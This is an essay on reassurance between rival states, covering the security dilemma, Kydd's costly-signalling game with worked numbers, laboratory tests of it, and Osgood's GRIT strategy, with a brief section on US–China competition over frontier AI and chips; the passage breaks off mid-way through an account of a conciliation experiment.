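# Costly signals and graduated tension reduction between AI rivals

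## Why can't a peaceful state simply say so?

In international relations, reassurance is one state's attempt to convince another that it does not intend to attack or exploit it. Governments have tried speeches, treaties, troop withdrawals and state visits, and scholars have argued since the early Cold War about which of these a suspicious rival has reason to believe. Much of the debate concerns costly signals, which are acts that a peaceful government would accept more readily than a predatory one would. In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Charles Osgood made a related proposal, in which one side announces and takes small steps to reduce tension, then takes larger ones if the other side responds. Both ideas start from a problem that the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950.

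### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows and avoid dark streets without endangering anyone else, but states seldom have that option. Jervis built the concept of the security dilemma on this difference. Because no authority above states can enforce a bargain, those that feel threatened respond by arming themselves.

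The British navy is Jervis's plainest example. Britain depended on overseas trade and needed a fleet large enough to keep the shipping lanes open. A fleet that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whether or not Britain intended to. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain saw only a threat to itself. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring it any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right. The German navy was directed against Britain, but the British often overlooked what the Germans knew well, that German trade and colonies were vulnerable to British ships.

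Germany's aims complicate that case. Numbers help show how two states that both want only safety can reach the same outcome. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) give each outcome a value, with higher values being better. "Arming" here means any competitive move.

| Outcome | Value to a state that wants only security | Value to a state that wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
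| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It arms, its rival holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back, its rival arms | −1 | −1 |

A state that wants only security prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but it does not know whether its rival also wants only security or wants to expand. Suppose it puts the chance that the rival wants only security at *t*, and expects such a rival to hold back and an expansionist one to arm. Holding back is then worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*) and arming is worth *t*, so holding back is better only if *t* is above one half. If two states that want only security each put the chance at 40 per cent, both will arm and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had held back.

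The decision depends heavily on the bottom row, which shows the loss from being caught unarmed. If that loss is 9 instead of 1, the state needs to be 90 per cent sure before it holds back. Jervis ranked the fear of being exploited as the strongest force behind the dilemma and noted that officials can disagree about how large the danger is. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) show more generally, in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, that once mistrust passes a certain level, conflict is the only stable outcome of the game, even if both players would rather have peace.

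A single decision to arm becomes a race because each side treats the other's weapons as evidence of hostile intent. Jervis traced this to a failure of empathy. A government that knows its own aims are defensive tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it sees no innocent explanation for the rival's alarm. During the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which felt the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. Senator Tom Connally agreed, comparing the treaty to a law against burglary. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was an admission of aggressive intent. But a frightened Soviet Union would have objected too, and the United States would have responded to either objection by building more arms, giving a frightened Soviet Union more reason to fear.

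### Two types of state with the same story

Writers on signalling simplify the uncertainty by assuming that a state is one of two types, where "type" means the hidden fact about what it wants. A security-seeking state prefers mutual restraint to exploiting a restrained rival. An expansionist state would exploit that restraint if it could, a motive Charles Glaser calls "greed" in *Rational Theory of International Politics*. Trust here means the probability that one state assigns to the other being security-seeking, which is the *t* in the calculation above. Real governments mix the two types and change over time, but the simplification isolates a worried neighbour's question, which is whether the other state would exploit its restraint.

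Saying so doesn't distinguish a security-seeking state from an expansionist one, because both have reason to claim they are peaceful. A security-seeking state says it is peaceful because it is, and because it wants to avoid an arms race. An expansionist state says so because neighbours that believe the claim will not form alliances or build defences. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, adds that the greediest states may prefer to press their demands at once and accept the opposition. Other expansionist states benefit from posing as harmless, at least until they are strong enough to stop pretending.

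A declaration of peaceful intent is cheap talk, a statement that a state can make without sacrificing anything, whether or not it is security-seeking. Imagine a hundred possible rivals, of which forty are security-seeking. If all hundred announce that they want peace, a listener who hears one of them still has a 40 per cent chance of facing a security-seeking state. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain that Hitler's arms programme was defensive. Chamberlain set the assurance aside and reasoned from Germany's weapons. As Jervis recounts, he answered that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what it could want further armaments for.

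Honest statements are no more reassuring when both sides make them. At the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference in Singapore, the American defence secretary said that his country's policy on Taiwan had not changed and that China was altering the status quo. His Chinese counterpart said that Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders were altering it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the exchange to show how two governments can each claim to defend the same status quo and take the other's claim as a provocation.

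Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models a threatened state that can arm, change its alliances or strike first, whereas older models let it only stand firm or back down. In this model, diplomatic statements alone can change what an adversary believes. One interpretation is that a hostile statement may provoke damaging countermeasures, so a state will hesitate to make one unless it is serious. This helps a state that wants to be feared more than one that wants to be trusted, because a promise of good behaviour doesn't provoke countermeasures.

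### What makes a signal costly

If each of the hundred rivals could scrap its bridging equipment and heavy tanks instead of making a speech, thirty-two of the forty security-seeking states might do it. Only twelve of the sixty expansionist states might, because they were planning to use the equipment. Thirty-two of the forty-four states that took the step would then be security-seeking, so a neighbour that sees the step should raise its trust from 40 per cent to about 73. With the values in the table, that is enough for the neighbour to choose restraint over arming.

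A gesture builds trust when a peaceful state would make it more readily than an expansionist one. The price of the tanks did not directly matter. A government that publicly burned a billion dollars would prove only that it was rich, since an expansionist government with the same budget could do the same. As Yoder puts it, a credible signal has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not be costly to an honest one. In practice it is usually costly to both. Any state that disarms risks attack, but an expansionist state also gives up the conquests it had hoped for. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) models this difference formally and finds that states can reassure each other if the trustworthy ones will take more risks for cooperation than the untrustworthy ones.

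Jervis had already looked for such a gap in the kinds of weapons that states buy. A country with only forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them cannot threaten anyone, so an expansionist government will not settle for those alone. But building forts is a much weaker sign of peaceful intent than relying on them. Neighbours have to judge a state by what it has given up, and it can build forts without giving up any ability to attack. Hitler fortified Germany's western border too, and in 1936 his foreign minister explained that once France could not enter German territory, the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel differently about their foreign policies.

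### Reassurance and deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring unacceptable losses. The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state, as Glaser (2024) describes it in *Fear Factor*, is to strengthen one's military advantages, communicate resolve, and weaken the adversary economically and politically. Glaser finds the choice harder when the adversary is insecure, because of the security dilemma. A frightened government would also expect each of these measures from a country preparing to attack it.

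Mistaking an aggressive rival for a peaceful one is harmful, and so is the reverse. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Jervis judged that their policy was well suited to a Germany that accepted the status quo, but that it helped destroy Europe. In the 1920s, France had kept a larger army and moved quickly against any German assertiveness, which Jervis thought may have created needless hostility.

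The two policies overlap. Yoder cites the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat such as "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the target believes that stopping will save him, so every threat must include an assurance. Some military measures also serve both purposes. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both gain if the Soviets protected their missiles in hardened shelters. The United States would lose some ability to coerce, but a Soviet government less afraid of losing its missiles would have less reason to fire them early.

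### Can a state know what its rival wants?

The main dispute in the field is whether any of this can work between great powers. Offensive realists hold that states can never be confident enough of each other's intentions to relax, and must compete for power even if they would prefer not to. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, has a theory that depends entirely on this point. He says in *Conversations in International Relations* that without permanent uncertainty about intentions, one cannot derive security competition at all.

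Sebastian Rosato has made the more detailed case in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) and a policy brief for the journal International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force, and they want to keep them secret. Ideology is a poor guide to intentions, since Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. Rosato thinks conduct is little better. Great powers rarely make deep arms cuts, because cuts leave them exposed, and delegates to the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree on which weapons were offensive. Even if a government could read its rival's present intentions correctly, it would still know nothing about those of the next leader.

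Critics such as Glaser and Kydd answer that states can learn a good deal from a rival's conduct, and they replied to Rosato directly in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). They argue that arming against a security-seeking rival gives up the gains of restraint and makes an enemy, and that informative steps are more common than Rosato supposes. If full disarmament is too dangerous, a state can begin with a smaller concession that an expansionist would still be reluctant to make. Jervis accepted that no government can bind its successors, but he thought the danger manageable where an attack requires weapons that are slow to build and hard to hide. Inspection then gives warning, so a neighbour need not arm today against what a future leader might want.

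In *Realists as Idealists*, Mearsheimer (2011) raises a further objection that applies even if the critics are right about signals. He points out that the first state to practise restraint will be among others that do not, some of them reckless. Its safest course may be to become much stronger than they are, though he accepts that this would frighten them further.

I think the main question is how much trust a state needs. Rosato shows that a government cannot be certain of a rival's intentions, but in the table above, a state needs certainty only when a mistake would be close to fatal. Where a state can survive being cheated, a modest rise in trust is enough to change what it should do, and Rosato's reasons for doubt do not rule out such a rise. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's argument in the laboratory and found some support for both sides. Players with peaceful incentives did use cooperative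 moves to recognise each other, but much less reliably than the model predicts, and less often when they started out distrustful.

### The rivalry over AI

Rosato expected the United States and China to compete intensely if China's rise continued, and wrote before AI became a large part of their rivalry. Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, can write software, sift through intelligence and find weaknesses in computer networks. A lead in frontier AI could therefore bring military as well as commercial power, and only one country can have the lead. The two countries also compete for compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. Few firms can make the most advanced chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China, later tightening some rules and relaxing others. The United States says the controls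 protect against Chinese military use, while China says they are an effort to hold back its development.

Rivals share some interests in AI. Both countries can benefit from a new medicine, and neither gains from an AI system that its own developers cannot control. But Jervis hoped that states could tell defensive tools from offensive ones, and AI makes this difficult. A model that finds software flaws is equally useful to an engineer repairing them and an intruder exploiting them, and satellite photographs of a data centre do not show a rival which of them is using it.

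## When does a step prove peaceful intent?

Andrew Kydd argues that a step proves peaceful intent when it is large enough that an expansionist state would rather cheat than take it, yet small enough that a security-seeking state will take it anyway. He made this argument in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* and developed it in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, using Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War as his main case. Yoder and Haynes restate the model with simple numbers, which let readers calculate how large the step must be.

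### A game in two rounds

Two states simultaneously choose whether to hold back or arm in each of two rounds. Each knows its own type but not its rival's, and both start with the same level of trust, *t*. After the first round, each sees what the other did and revises its trust before choosing again.

The table below pairs the values already given for each type of state. In each cell, the left number is State A's value and the right number is State B's.

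| Who is playing | Both hold back | A holds back, B arms | A arms, B holds back | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two security-seeking states | 2, 2 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| A security-seeking, B expansionist | 2, 1 | −1, 2 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Two expansionist states | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call the top row a stag hunt, in which each state does best by holding back if the other does too. The bottom row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by arming whatever the other does. In the middle row, where the types are mixed, the expansionist state arms, so its rival has to arm as well. A security-seeking state does not know whether it is in the top row or the middle one.

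These are the payoffs for the second round. The first round uses the same numbers multiplied by *a*, the size of the first-round stakes. If *a* is 0.5, the first-round payoffs are half as large. For example, the two states might decide this year whether to pull some troops back from a border, and next year whether to demilitarise the whole border.

The second round is the last, so an expansionist state will arm in it regardless of what happened in the first. A security-seeking state still needs trust of at least one half to refrain from arming. If trust starts below that, the first round has to raise it.

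### How large the first step must be

Kydd looked for an outcome in which security-seeking states hold back in the first round and expansionist states arm. This is a separating outcome, because each state's action reveals its type. Each state then trusts the other either completely or not at all, and two security-seeking states can hold back together when more is at stake. The outcome is stable only if neither type would gain by copying the other.

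An expansionist state that holds back in order to look peaceful gives up *a*, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the pretender gets *a* when it could have had 2*a* by exploiting it. If the rival arms, the pretender gets −*a* when it could have had 0. In return, a security-seeking rival will be fooled and will hold back in the second round, which is worth 2 to the pretender. The chance of meeting such a rival is *t*, so the pretence is worth 2*t* on average. It isn't worth the trouble if

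*a* > 2*t*.

A security-seeking state has a different calculation to make. With probability 1 − *t* its rival is expansionist, and holding back costs it *a*. With probability *t* its rival is security-seeking too. Holding back then brings 2*a* where arming would have brought *a*, and it also brings 2 in the second round, which the state would have lost by arming, since the rival would have taken it for an expansionist. So it will hold back if

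*t*(*a* + 2) > (1 − *t*)*a*, or, for trust below one half, *a* < 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

The step separates the types when it falls between the two limits.

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest step an expansionist won't fake | Largest step a security-seeking state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

As long as trust is above zero, there is some room between the limits, because only the expansionist gives up a chance to exploit its rival.

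The range of workable steps narrows quickly as trust falls, though. At 25 per cent trust, the largest acceptable step is twice the size of the smallest informative one. At 10 per cent, it is only a quarter larger. Deeply distrustful states therefore have to start with smaller steps and have less room for error. A step worth 0.23 is well within the range when trust is 10 per cent. But if trust is actually 9 per cent, a security-seeking state will find that step too risky, and if it is 12 per cent, an expansionist will willingly take the step to pass as peaceful. No government can measure its rival's trust to within a percentage point or two.

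The size of a step is also relative to what comes after it. The same troop withdrawal might be half as important as the next decision, or a hundredth. An expansionist state will accept greater losses to keep up a deception when the later prize is larger, so a withdrawal that is convincing before a modest agreement may prove very little before a decisive one.

### Steps that are too large or too small

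If a step is too large, security-seeking states refuse it, just as aggressive states do. Kydd calls this pooling, meaning that both types behave alike. Both arm in the first round, and because that reveals nothing about which type a state is, both arm again in the second, as in the world offensive realists describe.

If a step is too small and trust is below one half, security-seeking states take it and so do some expansionists. If every expansionist took it, the step would carry no information, nobody would hold back in the second round, and expansionists would gain nothing by pretending. Suppose trust is 25 per cent, so that 25 of a hundred possible rivals are security-seeking. All 25 hold back. If 25 of the 75 expansionists copy them, half of the states that held back are security-seeking, and a neighbour's trust rises to one half, the least it needs in order to hold back itself. With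 any more pretenders, trust would stay below that level. In equilibrium, expansionists pretend only some of the time and security-seeking states respond to a friendly first move only some of the time, and some security-seeking states still lose out when the stakes rise.

When trust starts above one half, small steps are even less informative. A security-seeking state would hold back at any stakes, so the upper limit disappears, but the lower limit keeps rising with trust. At two-thirds trust, an expansionist will fake restraint unless the first step is worth at least a third more than everything that follows. If the step is smaller, both types hold back in the first round and the expansionists cheat in the second. A patient expansionist would therefore build the same record of good behaviour on minor matters as a security-seeking state.

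The game has one more stable result, in which both states arm in both rounds at any level of trust, because arming is the best response for a state that is sure the other will arm. Kydd sets this result aside, as do Yoder and Haynes, arguing that states with enough trust would be unlikely to settle on a result that is worse for both.

### The Goldilocks objection

Offensive realists, including Rosato, doubt that steps of the right size exist in practice. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem". When states are frightened, any convincing step is too dangerous for a peaceful state to take. When exploitation is difficult and the danger is small, an expansionist state can take the step too and hide its aims until it has a better opportunity.

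Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a peaceful state cannot safely prove its motives when offensive and defensive weapons clearly differ and defence has the advantage, although most writers think these conditions are best for reassurance. When defence has the advantage, even expansionist states have reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them doesn't show that a state is peaceful. To stand out, a peaceful state would need to make a large concession that left it exposed. He concludes that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither offence nor defence has the advantage.

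Kydd's model addresses this problem by letting states choose the size of the step. If a large concession is too dangerous, a smaller one on a less important matter will do, as long as an expansionist would still want to cheat on it. Kydd wrote in 2005 that genuine security seekers can find a suitable set of signals "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The arithmetic above supports this claim, given his premises.

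But states can't always fit the size of a step to their level of trust. A treaty may need a minimum number of inspectors or missiles to be meaningful, and the formula then gives the range of trust in which a step of that size shows which states are peaceful. For a first step worth 0.9 of what follows, that range is about 24 to 45 per cent. Two states at 10 per cent trust would have to agree on a smaller step, and there may not be one.

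The loss from being caught unarmed is also rather small in the table. Suppose it is 9 instead of 1, as in the earlier example, and trust is 25 per cent. An expansionist that pretends now loses *a* if its rival holds back and 9*a* if its rival arms, or 7*a* on average, for an expected gain of 0.5. It will refuse to pretend once *a* is above 0.071. A security-seeking state, which also faces a loss of 9*a*, will refuse the step once *a* is above 0.077. Suitable steps still exist, as Kydd said they would, but the largest is only 8 per cent bigger than the smallest.

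So the objection is wrong if it means rational states could never find a convincing step. It is much stronger as a practical warning, especially when being cheated would be ruinous.

### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 participants, almost all of them undergraduates, at an economics laboratory at Purdue University. Over 18 sessions they collected 8,046 observations. In each game a computer paired two players at random and gave each of them peaceful or expansionist incentives, using the payoffs above converted into amounts from $0 to $1. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was peaceful, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds.

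The stakes in the first round ranged from one fifth to twice those in the second. After seeing their partner's first move, players guessed the partner's type and stated how confident they were, earning 50 cents if the guess was right. Then they played the second round.

Yoder and Haynes had designed the experiment to favour cooperation. In early trials, with trust at one-third, players had cooperated far less than the model predicted, so the researchers added the two higher levels of trust. The model predicted that peaceful players would hold back in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, and that in 14 every pair of peaceful players would hold back together in the second.

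As Kydd had predicted, cooperation between peaceful players was most common at intermediate stakes. When stakes were lowest, peaceful players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, so such a move was weak evidence of peaceful intent. When stakes were highest, they made nearly 85 per cent, but few players were willing to take the risk. Players raised their trust more after a costlier move.

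However, peaceful pairs cooperated much less than the model predicted. With all levels of trust combined, cooperation peaked at just over 40 per cent of peaceful pairs, when the first round was worth 0.6 of the second. At the highest level of trust, it peaked at 54 per cent, whereas the model predicted that every peaceful pair would succeed. Starting trust also mattered a good deal. When it was one-third, between 60 and 80 per cent of peaceful pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. By the formula above, any step worth between 0.67 and 2 should have worked for them, and two of their stakes, 0.8 and 1, were in that range.

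Yoder and Haynes worked out which first-round choice paid better given how people had actually behaved. Even when holding back was the better choice, peaceful players armed 43.4 per cent of the time, so justified distrust of their partners does not fully explain why they armed. At the highest level of trust, with the first round worth 0.6, holding back would have earned them 91 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for arming. After seeing a friendly first move, peaceful players who had armed guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for players who had held back.

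Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do, but may describe how some people think. Some of their players assumed the worst and others didn't, although everyone faced the same incentives. That would make worst-case thinking a trait of particular leaders or institutions, whereas offensive realists attribute it to the lack of any authority above states.

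It is hard to know how far this applies to governments. Officials with long experience might read signals better than students do, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge, and the shortfall would then be smaller. But ministers have more reason than students to assume the worst. A student who trusted the wrong partner in the second round lost 33 cents, while the same mistake by a minister could lead to defeat in a war. The students also knew the exact stakes and saw every move correctly, and governments have neither advantage.

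### Fear between states that trust each other

In Kydd's model, states are unsure what their rival wants. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, found that cooperation can collapse even when both sides are certain the other is security-seeking. In their model, the two states are unsure about the balance between attack and defence. If attack has the advantage, even a peaceful state does better by arming. If defence has the advantage, the states are in a stag hunt and would both prefer to hold back together. Each state gets its own slightly inaccurate reading of the balance.

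Suppose there is some lowest reading at which either state would hold back. A state that gets exactly this reading knows that its rival's is equally likely to be slightly higher or slightly lower. A rival with a lower reading will arm, so the odds that the rival holds back are at best even. In this model a state holds back only if those odds are better than even, so it arms, which contradicts the assumption that it would hold back at this reading. The same reasoning rules out any other lowest reading, so both states arm however favourable the true balance is.

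Both states may have excellent readings, and each may know that the other has one. The trouble starts at higher layers of knowledge, when a state is unsure whether its rival knows that it knows. Acharya and Ramsay don't expect leaders to reason through many such layers, but offer them as a metaphor for a leader's suspicions about how the other side sees things.

Acharya and Ramsay then let the states talk before choosing. In the versions of the game they could solve, talking made no difference, because each state wants its rival to show restraint, regardless of its own plans. By contrast, in a 2004 model by the economists Baliga and Sjöström, talk made an arms race less likely. The states in that model differed in how costly they found arming, which gave some of them reason to speak honestly. Acharya and Ramsay could not prove that talk fails in every version of their game.

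Yoder and Haynes answer that a model that allows only cheap talk cannot refute a theory about costly signals. Acharya and Ramsay largely agree, since they suspect costly signals would often work. They also say their assumptions fit the crisis before the First World War, when governments misjudged the advantage of attacking first, but not the years before the Second, when Germany wanted to overturn the existing order.

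However, the reply overlooks that Kydd's steps work by showing what a state wants, and in this model both states may already know what the other wants. A step would have to do something else, such as making it less dangerous to be caught unarmed. Cooperation collapses when a state would lose more by being caught unarmed than by cheating a peaceful rival. The two losses are equal in the payoffs used for Kydd's game, so a slightly larger loss from being caught would be enough to cause the collapse. Acharya and Ramsay also give an example in which a state loses 8 by cheating a peaceful rival and 4 by being caught, and cooperation becomes possible again.

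### Signals that the rival misreads

A step can also fail because the other side misses or misreads it. A government may overlook a troop withdrawal, or mistake a routine exercise for a mobilisation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that cooperation eventually returns if the misperception is public, so that both sides know what was seen, but that a private misperception can lead to lasting conflict because neither side knows what the other believes has happened.

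*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) adds costly reassurance to a model of this kind. Two groups face each other over many generations. Each group is either normal and prefers peace if it feels safe enough, or bad and always fights. In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. Before they act, the older member can send a costly private message of reassurance. The younger member then sees what the older one does, sometimes wrongly, and remembers only that impression when its own turn comes to be the older party.

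As in Kydd's game, sending the message must require a moderate sacrifice. If the sacrifice is too large, nobody sends the message, and if it is too small, bad groups send it freely. The largest workable sacrifice depends on trust. If mutual peace is worth 1 and the sender thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the other group is normal, it will give up no more than 0.25. But the message never proves that the sender is normal, because bad groups copy it just often enough to leave the listener undecided between peace and conflict.

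Gyarmathy and Lukyanov find that normal groups use the message only after an alarming memory, and that the message prevents some conflicts but does not shorten those that begin. Once a conflict begins, it ends only when somebody mistakes an attack for restraint. If people misread one action in ten, the conflict lasts ten periods on average.

These more specific results need a better proof. A sender with a reassuring memory is more confident that its listener is normal than a sender with an alarming memory is, so it has more to gain from the message. Yet in the proposed equilibrium it stays silent. And when the message requires little sacrifice, a normal sender sends it and then attacks anyway, so a listener who understood this would have no reason to hold back. The general point about the size of the sacrifice doesn't depend on either part of the proof.

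A public overture also affects people who weren't party to it. Bad groups never choose peace in this model, so if everyone learns that an overture led to peace, they also learn that both groups are normal, and the peace can last. But a public failure can do lasting damage even when both groups are normal. If each side expects the other to fight from then on, fighting is the sensible response, and it confirms the other side's expectation. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels unless the public on both sides is ready to treat one visible success as a fresh start.

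## What is graduated reciprocation, and has it worked?

Charles Osgood wanted governments to reduce tension with rivals by making a long series of small, public overtures. He set out the idea in *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), a University of Illinois paper, and in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He thought the acronym, GRIT, suited a method that would take determination and patience. The government invites the rival to respond to each step. If the rival does, the next step can be larger; otherwise, the government keeps taking steps of about the same size.

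### Why Osgood expected a response

Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, blamed much of the arms race on a habit of mind he called psycho-logic. People find it easier to hold ideas that match in tone, so if "we" are kind and fair, "they" must be cruel and unfair. We then find it acceptable to send our troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border, but outrageous when the enemy does the same. Osgood recalled that many Americans in the 1960s could hardly believe the Soviet Union and China had become enemies, and suspected a communist trick.

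Osgood thought that fear strengthens the habit because people under stress fall back on their most familiar responses, so officials are least inventive when they most need a new idea. An immediate and tangible reward, such as the profit on an arms contract, also influences people more than a remote danger such as nuclear war. By this reasoning, frightening officials about war would do little good and might make them more rigid.

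According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), Osgood told a student peace group that every move in the Cold War brought a matching move from the other side, and that governments so quick to copy threats might also copy friendly gestures. Earlier that year, the Soviet Union had returned captured American airmen, and President Kennedy had repeated that U-2 spy flights had stopped. Osgood saw a marked improvement in how each country's press portrayed the other. In GRIT, as in an arms race, one side acts without a treaty and the other responds, but the steps are meant to calm rather than threaten.

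In *Unilateral Initiatives*, written in the mid-1960s, the sociologist Horowitz admired the moral purpose of such schemes but doubted their psychology. He argued that officials who behave irrationally under stress will not become reasonable just because the other side has. He also thought that the Cold War was a conflict of national interests, which warmer feelings would not remove. Osgood's own theory supports the first objection, since it predicts that a government affected by psycho-logic will dismiss a concession as a trick. Osgood wrote many of his rules to overcome that reaction.

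### The rules

Osgood's first concern was safety. A state using GRIT keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack at its own level. Osgood thought the deterrent allowed a state to take risks, but he wanted it no larger than retaliation required. The state begins in regions where tension is lowest. It also varies its steps, for example by closing a foreign base, then easing a trade restriction, then inviting the rival's scientists to visit. This variety keeps any one part of its defences from becoming too weak and gives the rival several ways to respond.

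Each step should look like part of a settled policy. The government announces each step in advance, says it is meant to reduce tension, and starts with a modest one, because a large, sudden concession could look like a loss of confidence and tempt the rival to press harder. Osgood also opposed mixing concessions with threats, because he thought each destroyed the other's credibility. He wanted a government to control its peace policy as tightly as it would a war.

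The announcement invites a response but doesn't specify its form. Naming an exact response would make it sound like a demand, with a penalty for refusing. Osgood also believed that nothing softens an opponent as much as choosing to reciprocate.

The government announces each step and takes it on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. If the rival does not reciprocate, the government continues for "a considerable period". Osgood compared this to pounding steadily on a nail, and admitted that most military men hated the idea. Because rivals are so suspicious, he wanted steps whose meaning was obvious and which the other side could check. One suggestion, in The Harvard Crimson, was to make the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

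The scheme changed over the years. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from Osgood's 1962 book, including one that governments should keep each step unpredictable until they announced it. By 1983 Osgood had dropped that rule and listed ten rules, four of them about security. The non-proliferation specialist Sarah Bidgood notes that his later criteria put much more emphasis on protecting the first mover from a rival that cheats.

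Even so, none of the ten rules calls for punishing a rival that exploits a concession. The government keeps the forces to answer an attack in kind, but if a rival quietly accepts every concession and gives nothing back, the only penalty is that the government does not enlarge its next one.

### GRIT and tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is a simpler strategy for dealing with a rival. A player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, so it punishes every betrayal immediately. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. But two tit-for-tat players already in an arms race will stay in it, because each keeps copying the other's last hostile move. With GRIT, one player makes a friendly move without having received one. A tit-for-tat rival will copy that move and each larger one that follows.

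The values used earlier for a security-seeking state show when such a move is worth making. In a standoff, where both sides arm, each gets 0. Suppose one state takes a step of size *s*. If the rival answers, the step is worth 2*s*, and if the rival does nothing, the state loses *s*. With a probability *q* of an answer, the step pays on average if

2*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/3.

If being caught unarmed costs 9 instead of 1, *q* has to be above 82 per cent.

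A smaller step reduces the possible loss and the possible gain by the same proportion, so the state still needs the same odds. Osgood's security rules could change the odds it needs. A state that closes one base but keeps its nuclear deterrent does not risk ruin if the rival ignores the step, so its loss should be nearer to 1 than to 9.

Ten unanswered steps, each a tenth as risky as disarming fully, could still do as much damage together as one complete betrayal. Osgood's ten rules don't specify how many unanswered steps a government should take before giving up, while a tit-for-tat player stops after one.

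### Safe steps and convincing steps

Osgood worked out how much a state could safely risk when making a concession. Kydd also worked out how large the risk must be for an expansionist state to refuse it, a minimum that Osgood's rules don't include. A state protected by a nuclear deterrent may therefore follow Osgood's rules and make a small concession that an expansionist state would happily make too. This doesn't apply when the states have almost no trust in each other, because Kydd's minimum is then very low.

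Making later steps larger doesn't solve the problem. For example, an expansionist state might face three steps worth 1, 2 and 4, with a rival that will match each step until one of them cheats. In the earlier table, an expansionist gets 1 from mutual restraint and 2 from exploiting a restrained rival.

| When the expansionist cheats | What it gains in all |
|---|---|
| On the first step | 2 |
| On the second step | 1 + 4 = 5 |
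| On the third step | 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 |

The expansionist does better by waiting to cheat whenever the next step is more than half the size of the present one, and under GRIT the steps are supposed to grow. It would cheat sooner only if it expected the process to break down. The international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, has similarly objected that nothing in GRIT ensures a rival that behaved well on small matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation are higher.

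The objection is weaker if both sides can still retaliate after the last step, because an expansionist then has less to gain by waiting for that step. Osgood also hoped that reciprocating would change what the rival wanted. Kydd's model excludes this possibility because each state's type is fixed.

### The experiments

Psychologists have tested GRIT mainly with versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick ran an early test in 1968, using a miniature arms race in which players could turn missiles into factories. Players cooperated more with a programmed partner that matched or slightly exceeded their concessions than with one another.

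In *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, Betz (1991) compared GRIT with tit-for-tat. Forty men and forty women played a version of the game with six choices instead of two, which let them disarm by degrees. Their simulated opponent followed one of the two strategies, either with or without communication. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and GRIT with communication drew the most, which supports Osgood's insistence on announcing each step. In another experiment with the six-choice game, with 120 subjects, GRIT combined with tit-for-tat did no better than GRIT alone.

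The evidence on retaliation is less clear. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976) had sixty women threaten a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When a woman imposed the penalty, the opponent retaliated with 0, 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on her group. It then sent her a series of honest promises to cooperate.

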